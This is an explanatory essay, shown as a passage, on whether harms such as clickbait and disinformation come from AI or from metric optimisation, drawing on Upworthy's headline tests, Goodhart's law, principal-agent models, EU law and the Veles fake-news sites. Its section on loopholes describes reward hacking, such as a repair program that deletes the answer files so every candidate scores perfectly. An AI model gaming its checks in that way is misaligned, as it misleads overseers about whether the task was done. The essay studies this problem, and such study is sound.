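# Do harms such as disinformation and automated exploitation come from AI or from optimisation itself?

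## What does it mean to say that a hazard needs no AI?

Many harms that people blame on artificial intelligence (AI) also occur without it. A company, a public agency or a piece of ordinary software can raise a number such as sales, test scores or clicks, and damage things that number doesn't measure. One argument is that the danger lies in optimisation, the repeated pursuit of a better score, and that AI is only one way to optimise. The argument concerns attacks on computers, the exploitation of people and disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. It also matters for policy, because a rule written for AI will miss the same hazard when ordinary software produces it.

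Headline writing offers two cases similar enough to compare. Upworthy, an American publisher that started in 2012, ran a randomised trial for every article it published. According to *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), writers drafted several "packages" of headline and image, the website showed each visitor one at random, and editors followed the clicks on a dashboard. The editors decided when to stop a test, adjusted the packages and tested again if the results disappointed them, and chose the version to publish. Between January 2013 and April 2015 the site showed packages about 538 million times and logged 8.2 million clicks. The founders had seen early how much a title could matter. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after they renamed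 it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". *Linguistic effects on news headline success* credits experiments at Upworthy and its contemporaries with finding the style now called clickbait. In 2016 Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to show less of it.

In the other case a language model writes the headlines. Such a model has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can produce text of its own. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that after a model was given further training (fine-tuning) on the results of headline tests, the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, uses the same approach with Upworthy's own archive and reports that ordinary fine-tuning increased clickbait phrases ten- to twenty-five-fold. The technique, direct preference optimisation,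 takes two headlines for the same article and adjusts the model to make the one readers clicked more often more probable and the other less probable.

Both procedures select for clicks, and in Sudhir's version they use the same click data. Neither measures whether a headline represents its article fairly or whether readers regretted clicking. They differ in who writes the candidate headlines and who can reject the winning one. Upworthy's editors sometimes passed over the best performer, whereas nobody reviews the individual adjustments during fine-tuning. That may make the model more extreme, but the figures do not establish this, since we would need to know how often Upworthy's own writers used "shocking". The excess is not a fixed property of the model. *From What Works to Why It Works* also reports that supplying written hypotheses about why headlines engage people reduced the clickbait,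 without any penalty aimed at it.

### Automation, optimisation and AI

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk depends on how likely the harm is in a given setting and how severe it would be. Saying that a hazard "needs no AI" means that the source of harm can exist without AI, but AI can still greatly change how likely or severe the harm is.

An optimisation process is any repeated procedure that tries options, scores them and keeps those that score better. People, an institution or software can carry it out. Its objective is the quantity it is meant to raise or lower. This is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, such as clicks for interest. A proxy can be poor in more than one way. Sudhir shows two Upworthy headlines, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 displays and the other with 26 from 2,974, and attributes the second's 38% higher click rate to framing. Chance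 alone would produce a gap that size in more than a quarter of such tests. These counts are therefore a doubtful guide to which headline readers are more likely to click, and an even more doubtful guide to what they value.

An AI system is software whose behaviour is largely learned from data or inferred, rather than fixed by hand-written rules. The borderline is disputed, and where it is drawn greatly affects which hazards count as needing AI. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or code. An AI agent is a generative model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction.

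AI, optimisation and automation are different things, though people often confuse them. Automation only means that no human is in the loop. A script that mails one fraudulent letter to a million addresses is automated, but it searches for nothing and has learned nothing. Upworthy's newsroom optimised with people making every decision, while the software only distributed packages and counted responses. A translator who checks each sentence of a machine's draft uses AI without automating the job. A spam filter that an engineer has trained and then frozen shows learned behaviour without any continuing search, because the optimisation happened during training. The fact that a machine did something therefore doesn't show that AI did it, and even if AI did, the system may not have been optimising a score at the time.

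The phrase "automated exploitation" also needs care because it has two meanings. In computer security, it means using software to find and exploit flaws in other machines at scale, for instance by trying a known weakness on every address it can reach. In consumer protection and the study of online platforms, it means using software to take advantage of weaknesses in people, such as impulse, inattention or fatigue. The two can overlap, as when a deceptive message tricks an employee into giving up a password, but they require different evidence. Engineers can usually patch a flaw in a program, but they can't remove a human trait such as curiosity, and exploiting that trait is often legal.

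### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that optimisation can produce the hazard without any AI, and a single sound example proves it. The strong claim is that AI adds nothing important to the hazard that optimisation does not already produce. Establishing the strong claim requires comparing the world with the AI system to some baseline without it. AI-free examples cannot establish it, however many there are, because AI could still worsen a hazard that exists without it.

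AI can worsen a hazard that also arises without it, though vivid AI-free cases make this easy to overlook. Upworthy shows that a newsroom can arrive at clickbait with a click counter and talented writers. It does not show how much clickbait the same newsroom would have produced with a model drafting the variants, what each headline would have cost, or how many editors would have remained to reject them. It is equally wrong to conclude that a hazard needs AI because AI makes it worse. Banning the AI might leave most of the hazard in place.

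Whether a hazard needs AI depends partly on how it is described. "Deception for profit" needs no AI, while "a phone call in a cloned copy of a daughter's voice" needs it almost by definition. An advocate for either side can win the argument by choosing how specifically to describe the harm, so people have to agree on the description before they examine the evidence.

The Upworthy example shows that the search for clickbait needs no AI, but it is weaker evidence that the spread of clickbait needs none. Upworthy ran its tests on its own website with no learned component, while its reach came largely from elsewhere. Matias and colleagues note that at the end of 2013, Facebook users shared its articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. If the algorithm ranking Facebook's feed was a learned one, AI was involved in spreading them.

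A direct test of the strong claim must keep the objective fixed and vary the AI. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) comes close to doing this for headlines, although it measures click prediction rather than harm. It uses 2,892 headline pairs from later Upworthy tests, each with a clear winner, so guessing scores 50%. A language model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) picked the winner 53.7% of the time when simply asked, and 86.5% of the time after training on click records. A logistic regression, a far simpler program that assigns weights to words and word pairs, reached 69.4% on clicks from the same period.

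The small language model's success came mostly from the clicks, since without them it did barely better than a coin toss. But the simple program also learned from clicks and beat chance by only about half as much, so the kind of learner matters too. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, scored 72.1% when simply asked, with no clicks to learn from. For this narrow task, at least, the strong claim looks false.

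### The argument in research

Thomas (2019) made an early version of the argument in a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, and Thomas and Uminsky (2020) expanded it into a paper, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. They write that optimising metrics is "not new nor unique to AI", but that AI can be particularly efficient at it, even too efficient. Some of their examples do not involve AI. Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed its staff to sell each customer more products, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. English hospitals with a four-hour target for emergency care reported that they had met it for 90% of patients, but only 69% of patients agreed when surveyed. Their AI examples include YouTube, which took viewing time as a sign of satisfaction. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says that this rewarded conspiracy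 theories, because viewers who distrust all other media keep watching.

The bank and the hospitals are solid support for the weak claim, because they went wrong without any learned software. Thomas and Uminsky also argue that AI heightens the danger, relying mainly on a structural argument. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a single number, the cost function, so deep learning makes a measure the target by design.

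That shows that every such system is exposed to the problem, but not that it suffers more from it than a bank with a sales quota. None of their cases compares the same metric with and without AI, and it is doubtful that some of the AI cases involve AI at all. They count among the "algorithms run amok" one that led to the dismissal of teachers over their pupils' test scores, but a spreadsheet could as easily have caused the same trouble. Their remark about setting matters more for the exploitation of people. Companies collect clicks and viewing time in environments that they have engineered to be addictive, so the numbers record what people do under pressure and not what they would prefer in calmer surroundings. An objective built on those numbers makes exploiting people's weakness the goal, whether or not AI does the optimising.

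Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, move the argument from metrics to whole systems. Their target is research on algorithmic fairness, which tends to inspect an algorithm's inputs and outputs for bias. They propose to look instead at "optimization systems", which take in feedback from users in real time, act on the environment around them and keep adjusting to it for the provider's gain. Waze, Google's navigation app, is one of their examples. It can treat all its drivers fairly and still send them down a steep residential street unfit for heavy traffic, where the residents are not users and have no place in the calculation. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Overdorf and colleagues list seven that they regard as common:

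1. Disregard for non-users and environments, which lie outside the optimisation model.
2. Disregard for certain users, when the most benefit goes to a "high-value" subset.
3. Exploration risk, when the provider experiments and users or their surroundings bear the danger.
4. Distributional shift, when a system built on data from one setting flounders in another.
5. Unfair distribution of errors, when an algorithm achieves high accuracy overall by favouring the likeliest option and misclassifies minorities.
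6. Unintended actions that satisfy the stated goal by a shortcut, also known as reward hacking.
7. Mass data collection, which concentrates resources and power in a few data holders.

Distributional shift and the unfair distribution of errors require a system built on data, so they are closely tied to AI. The other five hazards do not require such a system. A bank can neglect its poorer customers by following a rule that a manager wrote by hand. Upworthy experimented on its visitors. Wells Fargo employees met sales targets by opening accounts without customers' permission, which is as clear a shortcut as any that a program has found.

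The full paper behind this critique, by Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, puts the idea into symbols. Let θ stand for the settings of a system, U(θ) for the provider's gain and B(θ) for the true benefit to society, and let B′(θ) be that benefit as the provider understands it. Suppose an unusually well-meaning provider, who considers every setting at which neither U nor B′ can rise without a loss to the other, and picks from these the one with the highest B′. Call it θ₁. Let θ₂ be the setting that the same provider would pick if it knew the true B. The externality is

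ΔB = B(θ₁) − B(θ₂),

and when ΔB is negative, society bears a loss because the provider worked from the wrong picture. If B′ equals B, this loss vanishes. For a class of smoothly curved functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that it grows roughly with the square of a small error in B′. They add that some harms escape the formula altogether, as when the goal is itself harmful: a facial-recognition system may be equally accurate for every skin colour and still cost the whole population its privacy. Real providers, moreover, may have no wish to maximise B at all.

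Nothing in the formula refers to AI. The settings θ could be the weights of a neural network or the sales quota of a bank branch. This generality helps support the weak claim, but not the strong one, because the formula cannot show whether replacing a clerk with a model makes ΔB worse.

### Where "AI" begins

Whether a case counts as AI-free depends on what one calls AI, and ordinary usage is little help. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to recommendation systems, chess programs and language models, and she says that discussing AI without a working definition risks incoherence. Some writers even call corporations "slow AI", which would make the weak claim false by definition.

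European law offers a definition with consequences. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act covers a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input what to put out, whether that is a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content. The system may adapt after release but need not. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, treat inference as the indispensable element. They count as AI both software that learns from data and software that reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded, and they place four families of system outside:

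- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation, even some that use machine learning, such as a program that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing by fixed instructions, such as sorting, filtering or averaging.
- Classical heuristics, with the example of a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a preset formula.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

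So the Commission does not count a good deal of optimisation as AI, but where it draws the line is unclear. Its guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, then a few pages later exclude the chess program, which is clearly a search method. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from an Irish civil-liberties group, objects that the Commission excludes systems for improving optimisation even though it gives the optimisation of a cost function as an example of an AI system's explicit objectives. A newsroom that used Jung and An's word-weighing program to choose headlines could be unsure whether it was using AI. The program learned its weights from clicks, yet the Commission mentions logistic regression among the long-established methods it uses to define the exclusion.

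The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), by contrast, does not make its risk assessment duty conditional on AI. Article 34 obliges very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, "including algorithmic systems". These risks include harm to elections, civic discourse and people's well-being. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reproduces the text, lists recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system" among the factors to examine. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, highlights recital 79, which covers how platform design can amplify social harms, especially where advertising supplies the incentive. The recital comes close to naming the objective as the source of the hazard.

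On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the same day it designated the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT an AI system but designated it because it searches the web and has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision as confirming that the Act is technologically neutral, or at least that it can reach services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

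The two laws differ in how they classify the systems that matter most for disinformation. Engagement ranking orders posts by the clicks, likes, shares or viewing time they have received or are predicted to receive, so it can be done with or without AI. A site can sort posts by clicks already received simply by counting them, but sorting by the clicks it expects from each user normally relies on a model that has learned from past behaviour.

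| System | Is its behaviour learned? | AI Act, on the Commission's reading | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity count | No | Outside, as basic data processing | Covered on a very large platform |
| Learned feed ranker | Yes | Inside | Covered on a very large platform |
| Language model | Yes | Inside | Covered where it forms part of a designated service |

The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the AI Act's definition of AI to face no requirements under it. The popularity count is still an optimisation process, since it tries posts, scores them by clicks and gives the best places to those that score well. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. A site-wide popularity count would seem to satisfy that rule, but it would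 reward a misleading headline for every click the headline drew.

The definition of AI therefore determines which claim a piece of evidence supports. Suppose a study finds false stories rising in a feed ranked by a learned model. If "AI" means only generative models, the study supports the weak claim, because the harm occurred without AI. Under the Commission's definition, however, the ranking model is AI, so the weak claim needs a case where a plain count or a human editor does the ranking.

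## How does pursuing a metric cause harm that nobody intended?

An editor who compares headlines by counting clicks uses no AI under any of these definitions, but the headlines can still become less accurate without anyone at the publisher wanting that. Clicks are only a proxy for interest, and the drafts also differ in tone, length, accuracy and other respects that nobody records. If the editor always keeps the version with the most clicks and the writers model their next drafts on it, after many rounds the headlines will have changed in every way that affects clicks, including some the editor never thought about.

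A quality that the proxy omits can drift, improve or decline, depending on how it relates to the proxy. If accuracy had no bearing on clicks, it would drift at random. If readers preferred to click on accurate headlines, accuracy would improve without anyone asking for it. It declines only if the drafts that get the most clicks tend to be less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that every headline contains some amount of interest and some amount of provocation, and that its click score is the sum:

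clicks = interest + provocation.

Both amounts vary independently from draft to draft and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so zero stands for an average headline. Suppose also that accuracy falls by 0.5 for each unit of provocation, and that the editor sees only the clicks.

Suppose a headline's click score is the sum of its interest and its provocation, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of 10 headlines has an expected click score of 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18. On average, half of that score comes from interest and half from provocation, because the two vary equally.

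| Headlines drafted | Expected clicks | Expected interest | Expected provocation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | −0.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −1.15 |

This example involves no AI, yet the larger search does about twice the damage. It also doubles the interest. The winning headline is worse than an average one only for someone who values one unit of accuracy more than two units of interest.

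A single large batch is a rather weak form of search, since doubling the damage once more would take about ten billion drafts. Repeated rounds are much more effective. If the writers start each new batch from the last winner and vary it as widely as before, ten rounds of ten headlines bring expected provocation to 10.9 and expected accuracy to −5.4, compared with only 1.77 and −0.89 for a single batch of a hundred. This assumes that clicks keep rising with provocation however shrill the headlines become, which is probably not true of real readers.

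### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had set targets for the money supply because it had moved in step with other things they wanted to control. His law, as Goodhart (2006) words it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he explains that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

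The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with the statistics that officials use to judge government programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people base social decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and that the indicator will then tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had presented a version of the paper in 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably has precedence over Goodhart.

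Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different losses, though people often treat them as one. Goodhart's law describes how a measure stops being informative. Campbell's law also covers damage to whatever is being measured, such as the education behind a test score. Campbell's law is therefore more directly relevant to harm, since a statistic can become useless without hurting anyone.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy:

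- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy also means choosing the error in it. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get players who are less outstanding at the game than they are tall.
- Extremal: an extreme value of the proxy can belong to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. Some wind gauges read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so the highest readings understate the damage to expect.
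- Causal: acting on a correlation can change it. A planner who relies on a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many in one area that they alter the wind. A teacher who simply raises pupils' grades has taught them nothing.
- Adversarial: other people have goals of their own and respond to the metric. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to collect it.

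These often occur together. The headline example is regressional, since provocation is the part of the click score that isn't interest. That alone would only make the winning headline less interesting than expected, with 1.09 units of interest instead of the 2.18 inferred from its clicks. The harm comes from the further assumption that provocation reduces accuracy.

None of the four requires a machine, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect to find them both in algorithms and in human institutions that rely on metrics. But they consider the subject especially important for AI, because the size of the effect depends on how much power is used to optimise the proxy. This counts against the strong claim, although they are reasoning about what more power would do, not measuring any AI system.

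### Employees with more than one task

Economists modelled the same problem before modern AI existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward part of the work. One of their examples was the dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes answers to statewide test questions.

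In the model, a principal (here the school authority) employs an agent (the teacher). The teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and the authority receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The authority can observe only basic skills, and only with some random error, so it pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher chooses the efforts that give the best balance of pay and personal cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom then ask which bonus rate leaves the two parties best off together. Provided that the teacher still puts some effort into both tasks, the answer is proportional to

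B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome further effort on one task becomes when the teacher puts extra effort into the other. C₂₂ measures how quickly thinking lessons become more burdensome as the teacher does more of them. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, and it can even become negative although basic skills are valuable. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows.

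In one model, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and work done without any care is worth nothing. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder loses money by spending time on care, so all the effort goes into speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed fails too, because the builder then puts no effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no incentives at all, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that the builder can switch effort freely between speed and care, and a builder with professional pride would respond less drastically.

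The mathematics applies to any agent that responds to the reward in this way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explicitly compares people who draft contracts with people who design AI. Both have to turn what they want into terms that someone or something can act on, and both leave things out. Paying a fixed wage is a remedy that does not carry over to AI as easily. It works because people do some good work without a bonus, but a search program with no score to raise has no basis for preferring one option to another, whether its rules are learned or written by hand.

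### Optimising an incomplete objective

Holmstrom and Milgrom show how a reward shifts effort away from whatever it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the outcome can become if the optimisation never stops. They imagine a person who values L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so continually raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The person gives an optimiser a proxy that covers only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises whenever any of those J rises. The optimiser changes the world gradually and, in the long run, pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

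Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume two further conditions. First, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They prove that the optimiser will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

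The proof picks any level of utility u and calls every possible state at or above it acceptable. Because this set is closed and bounded, one acceptable state has the highest proxy score. In that state, taking a little away from an attribute the proxy omits frees resources to raise one it covers. This pushes the score above the highest that any acceptable state can reach, so the new state must be unacceptable. An optimiser that keeps raising the score will eventually pass that limit, and every state beyond it gives the person less than u.

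One of the paper's illustrations is a content recommender whose designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent limited attention and screen space, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best balance is then 5 of each, a total of 20. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement and no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, a total of about 14.1. The loss is substantial, but the floor at zero limits it. The theorem's unlimited harm requires an attribute that can keep getting worse. Many real qualities do have a floor; for example, a headline can't be less accurate than completely false. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of the damage than about its size.

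Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the optimiser a robot, but they treat it as a black box and point out that their result holds "regardless of the optimization algorithm", so a sales department that met the assumptions would reach the same outcome. Like the externality formula of Kulynych and colleagues, the theorem supports only the weak claim, because it does not establish how soon an optimiser would reach that outcome.

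One of their remedies is to forbid the optimiser to change the omitted attributes, which is difficult when nobody can list them. Another is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. They prove that this helps as long as the optimiser wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. A faster optimiser can therefore do harm between revisions that a slower one with the same objective would not have had time to do.

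### When more optimisation keeps helping

Optimising a proxy is often useful, which is consistent with both models. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the optimal bonus is larger when the tasks support each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result doesn't hold if the optimiser can't affect what the proxy omits. Even when a proxy contains errors, whether optimising it is useful depends largely on how large the rare errors are.

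El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how probable very large errors are. Extreme errors are extremely rare when the tail is thin, as in the normal distribution, but when it is heavy, the probability of an error exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, and a single extreme value can dwarf all the others.

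*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that selecting strongly on a proxy can fail to improve the true value on average. The paper models the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of it, and considers only the options whose U exceeds a threshold. If the tail of X is thin enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of these options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V falls back to what it was before selection, because an enormous U is then almost certainly the result of one enormous error, which is unrelated to V. The paper calls this second case catastrophic Goodhart.

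A change to the headline example shows how rare, large errors do this. Suppose that one draft in a thousand happens to contain a sensational falsehood, which adds 20 to its click score however interesting it is. A batch of 10 contains such a draft about 1% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time. When there is one, it wins. The expected interest of the winner is then about 1.08 with 10 drafts and 0.97 with 1,000, so the editor who searches a hundred times harder gets slightly less interesting headlines as well as false ones. (A true heavy tail is worse than this, because there is always a small chance of an even larger bonus.)

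Thin-tailed errors protect a quality that the proxy partly measures, but not one that tends to fall as the proxy rises. In the original example, every quantity was normally distributed. Interest, which the proxy partly measured, kept rising with the number of drafts, but accuracy kept falling because selection favoured provocative drafts, which tended to be less accurate.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study cases where the error depends on the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stronger selection for the proxy still raises the goal without limit, but the correlation between goal and proxy fades to zero among the highest scorers. They call this combination benign. They also construct a case in which the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's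 tail is somewhat less heavy. So when the error depends on the goal, the weight of the error's tail doesn't by itself determine whether selecting for the proxy harms the goal.

Evidence about real errors is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that replace human judges in scoring a language model's answers during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests thin tails. They caution that thin-tailed scores don't prove thin-tailed errors, and that in practice the errors are probably not independent of the true value. For click counts or sales quotas, we can use the theory to work out what we would have to measure, but not to predict the result.

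### Loopholes found by blind search

A proxy can also fail because it has a loophole that nobody noticed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprises, of this kind and others, from researchers who use evolutionary search. The method copies candidate designs, changes the copies at random, scores them on a fitness function and breeds from those that score best. It has no foresight or understanding of the task.

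In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep moving. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Another project tried to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier, and the search almost immediately produced solutions with near-perfect scores. These solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

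GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether the numbers a sorting program returned were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the correct answers. One candidate program deleted those files, and it and the other candidates then received perfect scores.

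Removing a loophole did not always solve the problem. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and eliminated the fast ones. Organisms that stopped reproducing when they received the test's inputs took over the population. He then made those inputs resemble the normal ones, but organisms spread that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by comparing each organism's reproduction rate with its ancestors' in the normal environment.

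These cases show that a process can find a loophole without intelligence or intent if it has enough variation and a score that rewards the result. They can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and chose from 90 submissions, which left out experiments that went to plan.

It is debatable whether the anecdotes are free of AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes them as cases of AI following the letter of its instructions but not the intent. Sims's creatures had small neural networks for brains, and the European Commission counts search and optimisation methods among the techniques of AI. But GenProg's basic loop of random edits and tests is simple and involves no model trained on examples. Someone who regards all evolutionary search as AI can still accept the bank's sales quotas or the teacher in Greenville as evidence for the weak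 claim. The anecdotes also show that software can exploit a loophole without anyone intending to cheat. More conventional AI does this too. Kwa and colleagues mention a system trained on a racing game that scored highly without completing the course.

### Harm to people outside the objective

In most of these cases the person who chose the proxy also cared about what it left out. The homeowner has to live with careless building work, and Sims could see that his creatures weren't walking. Such people have a reason to correct the proxy. That reason is weaker or absent when the harm falls on someone else (an externality).

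*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) gives the example of a company that assigns time slots for its water cooler. Waiting times fall, but employees no longer meet there by chance, and collaboration suffers. An objective can therefore leave out people inside the organisation that pursues it, as this one leaves out the employees. Here the damage eventually reaches the company too, but when a navigation app fills a street with traffic, the harm to residents may not affect the app's maker.

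The economist's remedy is to internalise the externality by making it part of what the optimiser has to minimise. In the simplest version by Nokhiz and colleagues, the original cost f(x) of a decision x becomes

f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x),

where E⁻ stands for harm to outsiders, E⁺ for benefits to them, and γ and δ for the weight that each receives. A tax on the harm, or a cap on its total amount, can serve the same purpose. All of these require someone to identify the people affected, estimate what they lose and decide how much it should count.

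The headline example shows why a publisher might not correct its metric voluntarily. If the editor could measure accuracy and scored each draft by clicks plus twice its accuracy, provocation would cancel out, leaving only interest. The expected interest of the best of 10 headlines would rise from 1.09 to 1.54, and the chosen headline would be, on average, as accurate as a randomly chosen one. But its expected click score would drop from 2.18 to 1.54. With 1,000 drafts it would drop from 4.58 to 3.24, so the loss in clicks grows as the number of drafts increases.

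## Does disinformation spread without AI?

Publishers who want only advertising income have no reason to give up clicks for accuracy, and some find that invented stories earn more than real ones. If they present these stories as news, they are spreading disinformation, even if they don't care what readers believe.

A false story needs someone to produce it, people to share it and, on most platforms, a rule that selects it to be shown to users. AI might be necessary for one of these steps and irrelevant to the others, so an example of one step happening without AI proves only that this step can happen without it.

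### Production

In November 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that residents of Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, had launched at least 140 websites about American politics. The residents, many of them teenagers or young men, earned money from advertisements and found most of their readers through Facebook. Some had tried articles for supporters of Bernie Sanders, but they told the reporters that articles for supporters of Donald Trump did best. The most successful articles were sensational and often false.

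Like Upworthy's headline tests, this was an optimisation process. The owners tried different stories, watched the traffic and kept to what worked. They didn't select stories for accuracy, and inventing a story takes less time than reporting one.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, had political aims as well. According to an American indictment of February 2018, it employed hundreds of people, including some who worked in day and night shifts posing as Americans on social media. The agency also allegedly tracked how large its online groups grew and how many comments and responses its posts drew.

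Producing disinformation doesn't require AI. In both cases people wrote the material, years before generative models could produce a convincing article at almost no cost. The Veles business as a whole is a weaker example of disinformation spreading without AI, because it depended on Google's advertising system and Facebook's feed, which both used programs that had learned to predict clicks. Deception through older channels is a clearer example. *The cultural ecology of social media* points out that misinformation is not specific to social media, and that it can have much more impact when it comes from traditional media and especially from public figures.

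### Sharing

The best-known measurements of how false stories spread come from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study traced how claims investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. It found about 126,000 cascades, involving some 3 million people. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets that starts from one original tweet.

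Vosoughi and colleagues found that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories, even after controlling for the age, activity and following of the account that posted first. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political stories travelled further than any other kind of false story.

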